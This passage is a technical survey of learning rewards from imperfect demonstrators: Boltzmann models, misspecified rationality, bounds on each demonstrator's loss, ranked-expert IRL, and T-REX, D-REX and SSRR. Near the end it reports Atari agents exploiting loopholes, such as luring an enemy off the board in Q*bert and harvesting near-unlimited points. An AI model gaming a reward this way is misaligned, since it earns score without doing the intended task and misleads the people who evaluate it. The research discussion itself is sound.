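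These figures concern the size of the saving. If the question is only which road is faster, the more reliable driver is always the better source. One trip by the cab driver is enough to tell a five-minute saving from a five-minute loss with at most a 5% chance of error, whereas Xing's bound requires at least 14 trips by the commuter.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, built an algorithm around this trade-off. They simulated 21 teachers with the same taste in restaurants and β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the algorithm drew two restaurants at random and asked the teacher whose answer would, on average, most improve its estimate of the reward. This gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random one, or always asking a teacher with a β of 1. Highly rational teachers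 were the best choice early on, because their answers quickly settled which restaurants were better, but less rational teachers became the best choice later, because their mistakes helped settle how much better those restaurants were. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, extended the approach to teachers who also differ in how much it costs to ask them.

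Barnett and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges on the true reward if every teacher's β is positive and finite. However, their algorithm is given each β in advance, which fixes the scale of the reward. Choices alone can't determine that scale. They acknowledge that a real system may not have this information about β.

*Human irrationality* uses the same kind of choice to prove that perfect behaviour can contain no information about a reward. One action is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser takes the valuable action whatever the number is. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with a different probability for each number, so unlimited observations identify the number exactly, again provided the observer knows β.

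Other kinds of irrationality can also make it easier to infer what someone values. In the same paper's driving simulation, a car merges into traffic while its driver gives one of four possible weights to keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four weights led to much the same manoeuvre, and an observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned could do practically no better than guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a heavy weight on speed led to overtaking off the edge of the road, while lighter weights led to an ordinary merge. The observer's uncertainty then fell by about as much as if two of the four possibilities had been ruled out. In small random environments, given enough data, all but one of the kinds of irrationality tested led to better inference than perfect rationality did at their most favourable intensity, but many other settings made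 inference worse.

Perfect choosers reveal more than these examples suggest if their options vary. If a driver who makes no mistakes pays a two-euro toll to save nine minutes but not to save eight, we learn quite precisely how much they value a minute. Mistakes add the most information when the same few options keep coming up, as on a daily commute.

### The cost of a wrong β

The advantage of learning from imperfect choosers depends on modeling their imperfection correctly. The mildest error is using the wrong β, which only rescales the reward when there is plenty of data on one person at one junction, but can be much worse when there is little data.

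Suppose an observer is deciding whether the original shortcut is five minutes faster or five minutes slower than the main road, and sees the commuter miss the turn. The miss favours the wrong answer by 1.6 to 1 if the observer assumes the correct β of 0.1, but by 148 to 1 if the observer assumes a β of 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more generally that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Underestimating β is safer because the observer draws weaker conclusions from each choice, and if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward still fits the data as well as any other.

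Their experiments with simulated people in small grid worlds support this. For very noisy people, the usual default of β = 1 gave much worse results than a β fitted to 20 earlier responses, which did almost as well as the true value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a newer method. When demonstrations were few, deliberately assuming a less rational demonstrator than the real one gave the best results, and overall a slight underestimate of rationality seemed better than an overestimate.

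Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting β to simulated people who made systematic mistakes. This helped when the people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, fitting β often worked much less well than using a correct model of the bias. In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to give with slippery controls. It made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers fitted β by telling people which reward to pursue and watching how well they did. An app company has no such calibration data for its users, so it would need a method that fits each person's β without knowing the reward.

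### Mistakes that are not random

A low β describes an erratic driver. It doesn't describe one who is consistently wrong, and confusing the two can reverse the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues prove this for a choice between two actions, using maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed β for each demonstrator. When everyone contributes equally many choices, the road that the fitted reward favours depends on the sign of

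β₁ · (p₁ − ½) + β₂ · (p₂ − ½) + …

where p is the share of a driver's trips on the faster road. A cab driver with a β of 1 who is right 95% of the time adds 0.45. A visitor with a β of 0.1 who follows the tourist signs onto the slow road every time subtracts 0.05. Ten such visitors outweigh the cab driver, and the method concludes that the slow road is better. Giving them a low β was meant to limit their influence, but under the Boltzmann model an erratic driver would not go wrong every time, so their consistency looks like evidence.

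A driver who doesn't know about the faster road causes the same problem. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the observer mistakes the worst possible choice for a good one and learns the opposite of the true reward.

*Human irrationality* measured the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality by simulating people with various biases. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the observer concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

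How accurate does the model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the reward. But the proof has to place the person's deviations at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which real people are unlikely to do. Under a smoothness condition, they prove instead that

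expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

where c is a positive constant that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. It held up reasonably well in a test with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must set a spacecraft down on a pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a disaster.

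This fits the poor results in *Human irrationality*, because a bound proportional to the modelling error guarantees little when that error is large. Both papers support working on better models of how people make mistakes. But the people in Hong and colleagues' test shared a simple, known task, and the reward had only one unknown parameter, so the result is only modestly encouraging for inferring what drivers want from a trip across a city.

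### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing objects that, even when nobody is consistently wrong, people may split almost evenly between two options either because the options are nearly equal in value ("hard because close") or because the difference is large but hard to notice ("hard because hidden"). The standard model treats both cases as close. In the formula, attention multiplies the reward difference just as β does, so if attention varies from one choice to the next, the choice frequencies cannot separate its effect from the size of the reward difference.

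The proportionality check does not reveal a difficulty that lowers every driver's β by the same factor. Suppose the stakes at the market are as high as at the bridge, but a bend hides the queue on the slower road and halves every driver's effective β there. This halves both drivers' log-odds, so the ratio between them stays at about 3.5. The check passes, and the observer wrongly concludes that the choice at the market matters half as much as the one at the bridge.

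Uneven attention can change which option a model ranks first. In an example adapted from Xing, road A is best, B is second and C is worst. When only two roads are open, drivers choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. They choose B over C 88% of the time, because C's drawbacks are obvious only next to B. Most drivers choose the better road in every pair, but a model with a single β ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

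Unlike the hidden queue, this pattern can be detected from the percentages. If one reward and one β explained all three, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C. Here they add up to 2.4, while the log-odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, inconsistencies of this kind made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from many people on many questions can also produce such inconsistencies, as Xing notes.

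One of two kinds of remedy in recent work is to adjust β from choice to choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises using one fixed β for all human feedback on language models, because this treats systematic bias as uniform noise. The paper proposes altering β so that less trustworthy judgments count for less, which requires a way to recognise them.

The other remedy is to collect more than choices. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can add information about the size of a difference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a model in which each feature of a task has its own β. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter to them or because they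 were concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them, says which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. These targeted requests recovered people's preferences better than unguided ones did, both in simulation and with a real robot arm. A navigation app could ask its users similar questions about future trips, but for past trips it has only their choices.

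## How limits on each person's loss narrow the possible rewards

Inferring stakes from how often people make mistakes requires a model of how they choose, and a wrong model can reverse the result. Another approach needs only a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes. Suppose we know that a driver loses at most a few minutes a trip through mistakes, measured by the driver's own reward function. Then we can rule out any reward function under which that driver would lose an hour, whether the mistakes come from carelessness, ignorance or habit. We keep all the remaining reward functions, without guessing which is most likely.

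### One expert and one amateur

In a choice between two roads, watching a perfect expert does little to narrow the feasible reward set (the rewards consistent with what we know). Put each road's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the whole scale stand for 25 minutes. If the expert always takes the shortcut, we know only that the gap

Δ = r(shortcut) − r(main road)

lies between 0 and 1. The shortcut may save 25 minutes or nothing at all.

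We can add an amateur who always takes the main road and is known to lose at most 0.2, or five minutes, by doing so. The amateur's loss is exactly Δ, so Δ must lie between 0 and 0.2. Poiani and colleagues use a two-action case like this one to show how weaker demonstrators reduce ambiguity. If we draw every possible pair of rewards as a point in a square, the expert's behavior alone rules out half of the square, and the limit on the amateur's loss rules out 64% of the remaining half.

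The amateur takes a road the expert never takes and does only slightly worse, so the difference between the roads must be small. This inference depends on the amateur's loss being small, whereas people would usually expect to learn the most from a driver who takes the main road and does terribly.

An amateur who copies the expert therefore rules out no further reward functions, because any reward function that makes the expert perfect also makes the amateur perfect, and a perfect amateur meets any limit. A limit can also be too loose to rule anything out. Nobody can lose more than 1 in this choice, so a limit of 1 excludes no reward function. In longer tasks with a discount factor γ, the most anyone can lose is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, and a limit must be lower than that to exclude any reward function.

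### Amateurs who are sometimes right

Most amateurs go wrong only some of the time. If an amateur takes the main road on a share p of trips, the average loss is p · Δ, so a limit of ξ on the average loss gives

Δ ≤ ξ / p

The commuter misses the turn on 38% of trips. If we know that these misses add at most 1.9 minutes per trip, averaged over all trips, then the shortcut saves at most five minutes. For a driver who misses the turn on only 4% of trips, we would need an average limit of 12 seconds per trip to reach the same conclusion.

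On a trip with many junctions, ξ limits the total loss, which is the sum of the loss from each wrong turn times the number of times the amateur is expected to take it. If a visitor takes three wrong turns on every trip and loses at most six minutes in total, one of them could account for all six minutes only if the other two lose no time. The limit does not restrict the loss from wrong turns the visitor never takes, so amateurs with different bad habits narrow the set of possible rewards more than amateurs who share one.

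The method needs plenty of data about rare mistakes, because a small error in a small p causes a large error in ξ/p. To find the five-minute ceiling with a standard error of half a minute, we would need about 160 of the commuter's trips but about 2,400 trips by the driver who misses the turn 4% of the time. Poiani and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this cost. The number of observations must grow at least in proportion to

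ξ² / (ε² · p³)

where ε is the error we are willing to accept and p is the probability of the amateurs' rarest action. Watching amateurs also does not reduce the amount of data needed about the expert.

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later and fuller version of the paper by Poiani, Curti and colleagues, tests the method on a standard forest-management problem with ten situations and two actions. The amateurs were the intermediate policies that a planning algorithm produced before it reached the best one. With only the expert's behaviour, the loss from a wrong action could be as high as 10. Adding the amateurs' behaviour lowered this maximum considerably for many actions, and maximums estimated from samples were almost identical to the exact ones. But the researchers calculated the limit on each amateur's loss from the true reward function, which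 nobody has in a real application.

### Adding a minimum loss

Upper limits on loss alone cannot establish that a choice matters. If both roads have the same reward, nobody loses anything on either, so Δ = 0 meets every upper limit. A positive minimum loss rules out Δ = 0. If we know that the amateur on the main road loses at least 0.1, then Δ is at least 0.1. Poiani and colleagues prove the general version, in which the inequality changes direction. When we know a minimum loss, the everyday reasoning about bad examples is correct, since the most informative amateur behaves very differently from the expert and does very badly.

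The table gives the values of Δ that remain possible in the two-road choice. The last column gives the area that remains in the square of reward pairs, as a share of the area that remains when only the expert is considered.

| Loss of the amateur who takes the main road | Possible Δ | Time the shortcut saves | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 to 1 | 0 to 25 minutes | 100% |
| At most 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 12.5 minutes | 75% |
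| At most 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 5 minutes | 36% |
| At least 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 25 minutes | 81% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 2.5 to 5 minutes | 17% |
| Exactly 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 minutes | 0% (a line) |

A declared minimum or exact loss can contradict the observed behaviour. If someone declares that an amateur loses exactly 0.2, but the amateur drives just like the expert, no reward function fits both the declared loss and the behaviour, so the feasible set is empty. An empty set is useful because it shows that the declared loss was wrong.

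A range can even replace the expert. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define a feasible set for a single demonstrator whose loss lies between two known numbers:

L ≤ SubOpt(r, d) ≤ U

Suppose we have only the amateur's trips, and know that the amateur loses between 0.1 and 0.2. Then the shortcut must be better by that amount, although nobody in the data has taken it. (With three or more roads, we would know only that one of the others is better.) If we knew only the upper limit, Δ could be anything from −1 to 0.2, and the main road could be much better.

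### A crowd without an expert

Kim and colleagues also do without an expert, but they use upper limits on many demonstrators. A reward function stays in the set only if it meets every limit:

SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ξ_k for every demonstrator k

In the earlier example, a cab driver took the faster road on 95% of trips, but ten visitors on the slow road outweighed the cab driver in maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose we know that the cab driver loses at most 15 seconds per trip on average through mistakes. If the slow road were better by x, the cab driver would lose 0.95x, so x can be at most 16 seconds. If the fast road is better, the cab driver loses 5% of the time it saves, so it saves at most five minutes. The visitors' limits are too loose to change either figure, however many visitors there are. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL and a standard ranking method can both stay badly wrong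 on data for which the combined limits leave almost no room for error.

Checking a limit directly would mean comparing the demonstrator with every possible policy. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a result from linear programming. They look for a table v that gives each situation s a number satisfying

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (average v of the situations that a leads to)

for every action a. Any such table is an upper estimate of what the best policy can earn from each situation onwards, and the lowest possible table is exact. A reward function meets all the limits if a single table exists that is at most ξ_k above what each demonstrator k earns, after averaging over starting points and putting both on the same scale. Every condition is linear, so standard software can search the whole set at once.

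Adding a demonstrator can remove reward functions from the set but never bring any back. It removes some only if a remaining reward function would put the new demonstrator's loss above their limit. In the example, the fast road could still save up to five minutes, so a commuter who misses it on 38% of trips could lose an average of up to 1.9 minutes per trip. Limiting the commuter's loss to 2 minutes changes nothing, but limiting it to 1.2 minutes lowers the largest possible saving to about 3.2 minutes.

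New demonstrators are especially useful when they go where no earlier demonstrator went. To prove this, Kim and colleagues construct a reward function that gives the same reward for everything the earlier demonstrators did and none for anything else. The earlier demonstrators are all perfect under this function. A newcomer who spends 10% of the time elsewhere gets 10% less reward than they do, so a limit below 10% on the newcomer's loss rules the function out.

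### How close the crowd can get

Kim and colleagues define the error of the set as the largest loss that any remaining reward function would assign to the truly best policy. If the error is zero, the best policy is optimal under every reward function in the set. Their first theorem covers crowds that come close to the best policy:

error ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ξ

Here d* lists how often the best policy takes each action in each situation, and d and ξ are the behaviour and limit of any one demonstrator or of any weighted average of several. The distance ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences between the two lists. If all demonstrators meet their limits, their average meets the average limit. Because no reward exceeds 1, moving from that average to the best policy changes the reward by at most the distance between them. The theorem still requires at least one good demonstrator, because an average of several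 makes few mistakes only if most of the demonstrators in it make few.

The second theorem is meant for crowds in which nobody is good. Suppose there is also a ring road, five minutes slower than the shortcut, and a visitor who always takes it has a limit of exactly five minutes. Consider a wrong reward function under which the main road beats the shortcut by two minutes and the shortcut beats the ring road by six. The visitor would lose eight minutes, so this reward function is out. The visitor has never taken either of the better roads, but has helped to exclude a wrong answer about which of them is best. The proof splits the visitor's loss into three parts:

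SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k)

where r̃ is the wrong reward function and r′ is one under which d* really is optimal. In the example, this is 8 = 2 + 1 + 5. The total exceeds the limit if the demonstrator has almost used up the limit under r′ and the best policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under r̃ than under r′. Kim and colleagues prove that if such a demonstrator and such an r′ exist for every reward function that gives the best policy a loss above δ, the error of the set is at most δ.

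This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. If the shortcut were only one minute better than the ring road under the wrong reward function, the visitor would lose three minutes and that reward function would stay in the set. Other wrong reward functions reward only actions that the best policy never takes. The best policy gets no reward under them, so no demonstrator can get less, and the middle term cannot be positive. The condition as stated can therefore hold only if δ is large enough to cover all such reward functions. In a choice between two roads, δ would have to be as large as the whole scale, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

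Any method that uses only upper limits on loss faces a more general obstacle. Under a reward function that rates the slow road one minute better than the fast one and treats everything else as equal, nobody can lose more than a minute per trip. If every limit is at least a minute, this reward function stays in the set of possible rewards, whatever the crowd does. Wide coverage therefore cannot bring the guaranteed error below the smallest limit in the crowd, unless no mistake could lose that much anyway. This is why the slow road could still be better by 16 seconds in the example of the cab driver and the visitors. A crowd of poor drivers, all with generous limits, allows a much larger error.

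### Two tests with simulated specialists

Kim and colleagues' experiments gave better results than this might suggest, partly because they used one more piece of information. To pick a single reward function from the set, they compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse. They choose the reward function that puts the demonstrators' average reward furthest above the baseline's. This rules out indifferent reward functions, as a minimum loss would. (Knowing that one demonstrator beats another by some margin would also rule them out.)

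The first test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each carrying a traveller from its entrance to its exit. Simulated demonstrators used the portals they knew and walked as if the others did not exist. The researchers repeated the test on 20 random maps, with 100 recorded journeys per demonstrator. The table gives the truly best policy's loss under the learned reward function, so lower is better.

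| Crowd | Demonstrators | Combined limits | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each demonstrator knows one portal, all different | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The good result for the improving crowd is unsurprising, because its last demonstrator knew every portal and was perfect. The crowd of specialists is more interesting, because no member knew more than one portal in 20. Adding more specialists barely improved maximum-entropy IRL, while combining the limits removed most of the error. However, an indifferent reward function would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal. Choosing a reward function that beats the baseline rules out an indifferent one, but the scores do not show how clearly the learned reward function separates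 good routes from bad ones.

The second test avoided this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that took one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model had to score the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fitting the pooled data, in which each tool has one demonstrator who knows it and up to four who do not.

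The baseline in this test was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. The demonstrators differ from it only in sometimes naming the correct tool, so maximising their lead over the baseline favours correct answers even without the limits. Because Kim and colleagues compared their method only with maximum-entropy IRL, which was not given the baseline, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the limits and how much from the baseline. The tests are good evidence that specialists can be useful to a method that is given an example of bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that the limits help.

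### Where the limits would come from

To use these methods on real people, we have to set a limit on each person's loss before we know the reward function that defines it. Travel times would give us limits if we knew that drivers care only about time, but then there would be little left to infer. Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1 in both of their tests. They suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results on held-out data. This works if someone can tell whether a result is good, but held-out trips alone don't show this for drivers.

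Poiani and colleagues show how to calculate a limit without knowing the reward function if we know what is wrong with the amateur. One possibility is that the amateur plans perfectly with an inaccurate map. The loss is then at most

2γ · D / (1 − γ)²

where D is the largest difference, over all actions, between where the amateur believes an action leads and where it really leads. It runs from 0 for a perfect map to 2 for one that is completely wrong about some action. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 180 · D. No loss can exceed 10, so the limit is useless once D is above about 0.06. A visitor who thinks an open road is a dead end has a D of 2. A similar formula covers amateurs who are more impatient than the expert. If the expert's γ is 0.9 and the amateur's is 0.8, it gives a limit of 10, which again excludes nothing.

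Another source of these limits in the paper is similarity to the expert. An amateur who behaves almost exactly like the expert must earn almost the same reward. But this is true under every reward function, so a correctly calculated limit based on similarity alone cannot rule out any of them.

An auction experiment shows how badly a reasonable-looking limit could fit real people. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had 120 people play advertisers bidding for positions on a web page. They played in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each player a value per click, from 21 to 45 coins, so they knew the players' true values. They compared what each player earned in the second half of the game with what the best fixed bid would have earned.

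Average losses were between 10% and 20% in each version of the auction, but players with the highest value lost less than 6% and those with the lowest lost more than 50%. (The difference was smaller in coins, because low-value players had less to win.) A 20% limit for everyone would therefore exclude the true value of a typical low-value player, while a 50% limit would be much looser than necessary for high-value players. Values were assigned at random, so differences in ability cannot explain the pattern. Low-value players bid too much, perhaps because playing well meant accepting the worst positions. The right limit for each player thus depended on the value that the method was supposed to infer.

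Researchers can also set the limit from the data. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied advertisers on the search engine Bing. They worked out which combinations of value and loss were consistent with an advertiser's bids, then picked the value that required the smallest loss. They couldn't check their estimates against the advertisers' true values. Nisan and Noti ran an experiment in which the true values were known, and found this approach at least as accurate as standard methods, which assume that everyone responds optimally to everyone else. All the methods made large errors for low-value players.

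Limits on loss narrow the possible values in auctions because advertisers pay with money. An advertiser who valued clicks at nothing would lose on every click they paid for, so a value of zero fits their bids badly. On free roads, the smallest loss that fits any set of trips is zero, because a reward function that gives every trip the same reward fits them all. Tolls might narrow the possible rewards in a similar way, if we could assume that drivers care about the money.

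### What happens when a limit is too tight

All of Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the limits are valid. Suppose the shortcut really saves five minutes, but someone assumes that a visitor who always takes the main road loses at most three. That assumption rules out every saving above three minutes, including the true one. Observing more of the visitor's trips does not help, because they only confirm that the visitor takes the main road. Adding other drivers does not help either, because a new demonstrator can only rule out more reward functions.

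We also can't detect when this happens from upper limits alone. A reward function that rates every option equally satisfies all of them, so the set of possible reward functions is never empty. If we tightened every limit to zero, drivers who take different roads would all have to be perfect, and we would conclude that the roads are equally good. A minimum loss can expose the mistake. If we also knew that the visitor loses at least four minutes, no reward function would satisfy both that minimum and the limit of zero, and the set would be empty.

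The risk of having an invalid limit grows with the number of demonstrators. If each limit independently has a 99.9% chance of being valid, the chance that all are valid is 90% with 100 demonstrators, 37% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. A navigation app with millions of users would almost certainly have some invalid limits. Under strict limits, one unusual driver among a million can exclude the true reward function, even though that driver would hardly affect an average.

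Replacing the strict limits with a penalty would reduce this risk. Kim and colleagues did this in their language-model test, using a penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit and is averaged over demonstrators. One invalid limit among a thousand then has only a thousandth of the weight, but the guarantees for strict limits no longer apply. The penalty does not help if most of the limits are too tight.

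Lazzati and colleagues propose a graded score for a different reason. They prove that when the number of situations is very large, as in driving, no method can estimate the full feasible set efficiently without further assumptions. They therefore score each reward function by how close the demonstrator comes to optimal performance under it. In problems where a modest number of features describes both the rewards and the effects of actions, the data needed to model those effects grows with the number of features, not the number of situations. A researcher can then test particular reward functions without mapping the whole set. But to decide which scores are good enough, the researcher must still say how much a demonstrator might be losing.

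## Learning from known differences in skill

Setting a limit on a driver's loss requires a numerical estimate, and it is often easier to say which driver did better. For example, a taxi company knows which of its drivers earn the most, and a video game records players' scores. A ranking doesn't show how much better one demonstrator did than another, or why, but it can still rule out many reward functions.

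### What a ranking adds

Suppose three drivers make the same trip and care only about minutes and traffic lights. We know how well each driver did, judged by the values they share.

| Rank | Minutes | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 25 | 4 |
| Third | 22 | 16 |

The first driver passed six more lights than the second but arrived five minutes sooner, so avoiding a light must be worth less than 50 seconds. The second driver took three minutes longer than the third but passed 12 fewer lights, so avoiding a light must be worth more than 15 seconds. We get this lower limit from knowing that the second driver did better than the third, even though nobody would want to copy either trip. If we knew only that the first driver did best, avoiding a light might be worth no time.

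Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove that an expert's behaviour can hide differences of this kind. In their example, the expert always takes one action, and one of the other two actions is far worse than the other. A reward function that scores both of these at zero still makes the expert optimal. Their remedy is to sort demonstrators into ranks and look for feature weights w such that

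w · μ_i < w · μ_j whenever j ranks above i

where μ_i lists demonstrator i's average feature totals. Many weights usually qualify, so the method picks the ones that put the widest gaps between the ranks, and it accepts a few misplaced demonstrators at a penalty. (The preference for wide gaps is only a way of choosing. The true reward may separate the ranks by very little.)

Castro and colleagues tried this on GPS records from taxis in Hangzhou. They ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, then took ten drivers each from the top, middle and bottom. The resulting reward was high at the airport, although the top drivers did not go there very often, and low on the mountain roads, where few people wait for taxis. These results are plausible, but nobody checked whether a driver who followed them would find more passengers. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted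 it almost unchanged in 2019, with a preface warning that much of it needed rewriting.

The ranking may also be wrong. Castro and colleagues did not separate rush hour from the night shift. A driver who works only at rush hour may rarely be without a passenger, whichever roads they choose, and the method would attribute this to the roads. The researchers also had trouble finding a good ranking for ordinary route choice. They got better results by removing demonstrators who seemed to be ranked wrongly, but if a driver's low rank was correct and the reward function was wrong, this would remove the evidence against the reward function.

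### Scoring beyond the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) extended the use of rankings to problems too complex to describe with a short list of features in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, starts from a few recordings ranked from worst to best. In most of their tests on Atari video games, it took 6,000 pairs of short clips from 12 recorded games. Each clip was given the rank of its game. A neural network then scored every moment of a clip using only the picture on the screen, with the points and remaining lives hidden.

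Adding up the scores gives each clip a total R. The network learns by reducing this loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −log [ exp(R_better) / (exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse)) ]

The fraction is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two clips. If the better clip totals 3 and the worse one 2, the fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the better clip's total relative to the worse one's. Finally, a program plays the game repeatedly, adjusting its play to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

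T-REX can outperform its demonstrators because it fits the trend across their ranked demonstrations rather than matching their average. If trips of 40, 35 and 30 minutes are ranked from worst to best, a reward that falls with every minute explains the ranking. That reward also places a 20-minute trip above all three, even though no demonstrator drove one.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled the demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221, but in Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. These figures come from the best of three training runs for each game. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, but T-REX also beat the best of a set of novice human players in three of five games.

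The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In one simulated robot task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Paid online workers who ranked the Atari recordings by watching them got 63% to 88% of the pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games using their rankings.

A high score did not always mean that T-REX had found the right reward. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, although its learned reward predicted the true scores poorly. The program had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with close scores.

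The ranking also contributes less than the number of pairs suggests. Twelve recordings form 66 pairs, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, 55 of those comparisons follow from adding up the 11 between neighbours in the ranking. Cutting the recordings into thousands of clips gives the network more to train on but adds no new judgments about which game was better.

### Rankings made from noise

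If nobody has ranked the demonstrations, researchers can make worse ones on purpose. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) does this with a method called D-REX. D-REX first trains a program to imitate the demonstrator, then makes the program act at random for a set share of the time, ranging from 2% to 100% in the Atari tests. It ranks the resulting runs from least to most random and passes them to T-REX.

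If the commuter from earlier takes the faster road on 62% of trips, the imitation does too. Half-random runs take it 56% of the time and fully random ones 50%. Because this share falls as noise increases, D-REX infers that the faster road is good. Something equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. In effect, D-REX assumes that people want whatever they do more often than chance.

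D-REX works for the commuter but not for a visitor who always follows the tourist signs onto the slow road. Adding noise to the visitor's driving sends some trips down the faster road, and D-REX infers that the faster road is bad. The method assumes only that the demonstrator does better than chance overall, and a driver can do that and still do worse than chance at one junction.

The case for making many rankings is that each one can exclude a large share of the remaining rewards. Brown and colleagues prove that if comparisons pointed in random directions, k of them would be enough to remove a share

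1 − 1/2^k

of the possible feature weights, so ten would remove 99.9%. Noise does not produce random directions, though, since every comparison is between the same imitation and a clumsier version of it. The proof therefore shows what varied rankings could do, and D-REX's rankings may do much less.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again using the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, it won by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, its average improvement over the best demonstration on Atari was 39%.

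Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a flaw in how D-REX spaces its rewards. With three runs at different noise levels, its loss is lowest when the middle run's reward lies exactly halfway between the other two:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

This holds whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none. The runs are in the correct order but the distances between them are wrong, which matters whenever a planner has to trade one thing against another.

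Chen and colleagues measured how noise lowers performance in ten games and robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. This curve had an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward function and a policy that imitates the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, fits an S-curve to the scores, and trains a new reward function to match the curve. Fitting the curve smooths out random errors in the rough reward, but systematic errors would probably remain because the scores all come from that reward.

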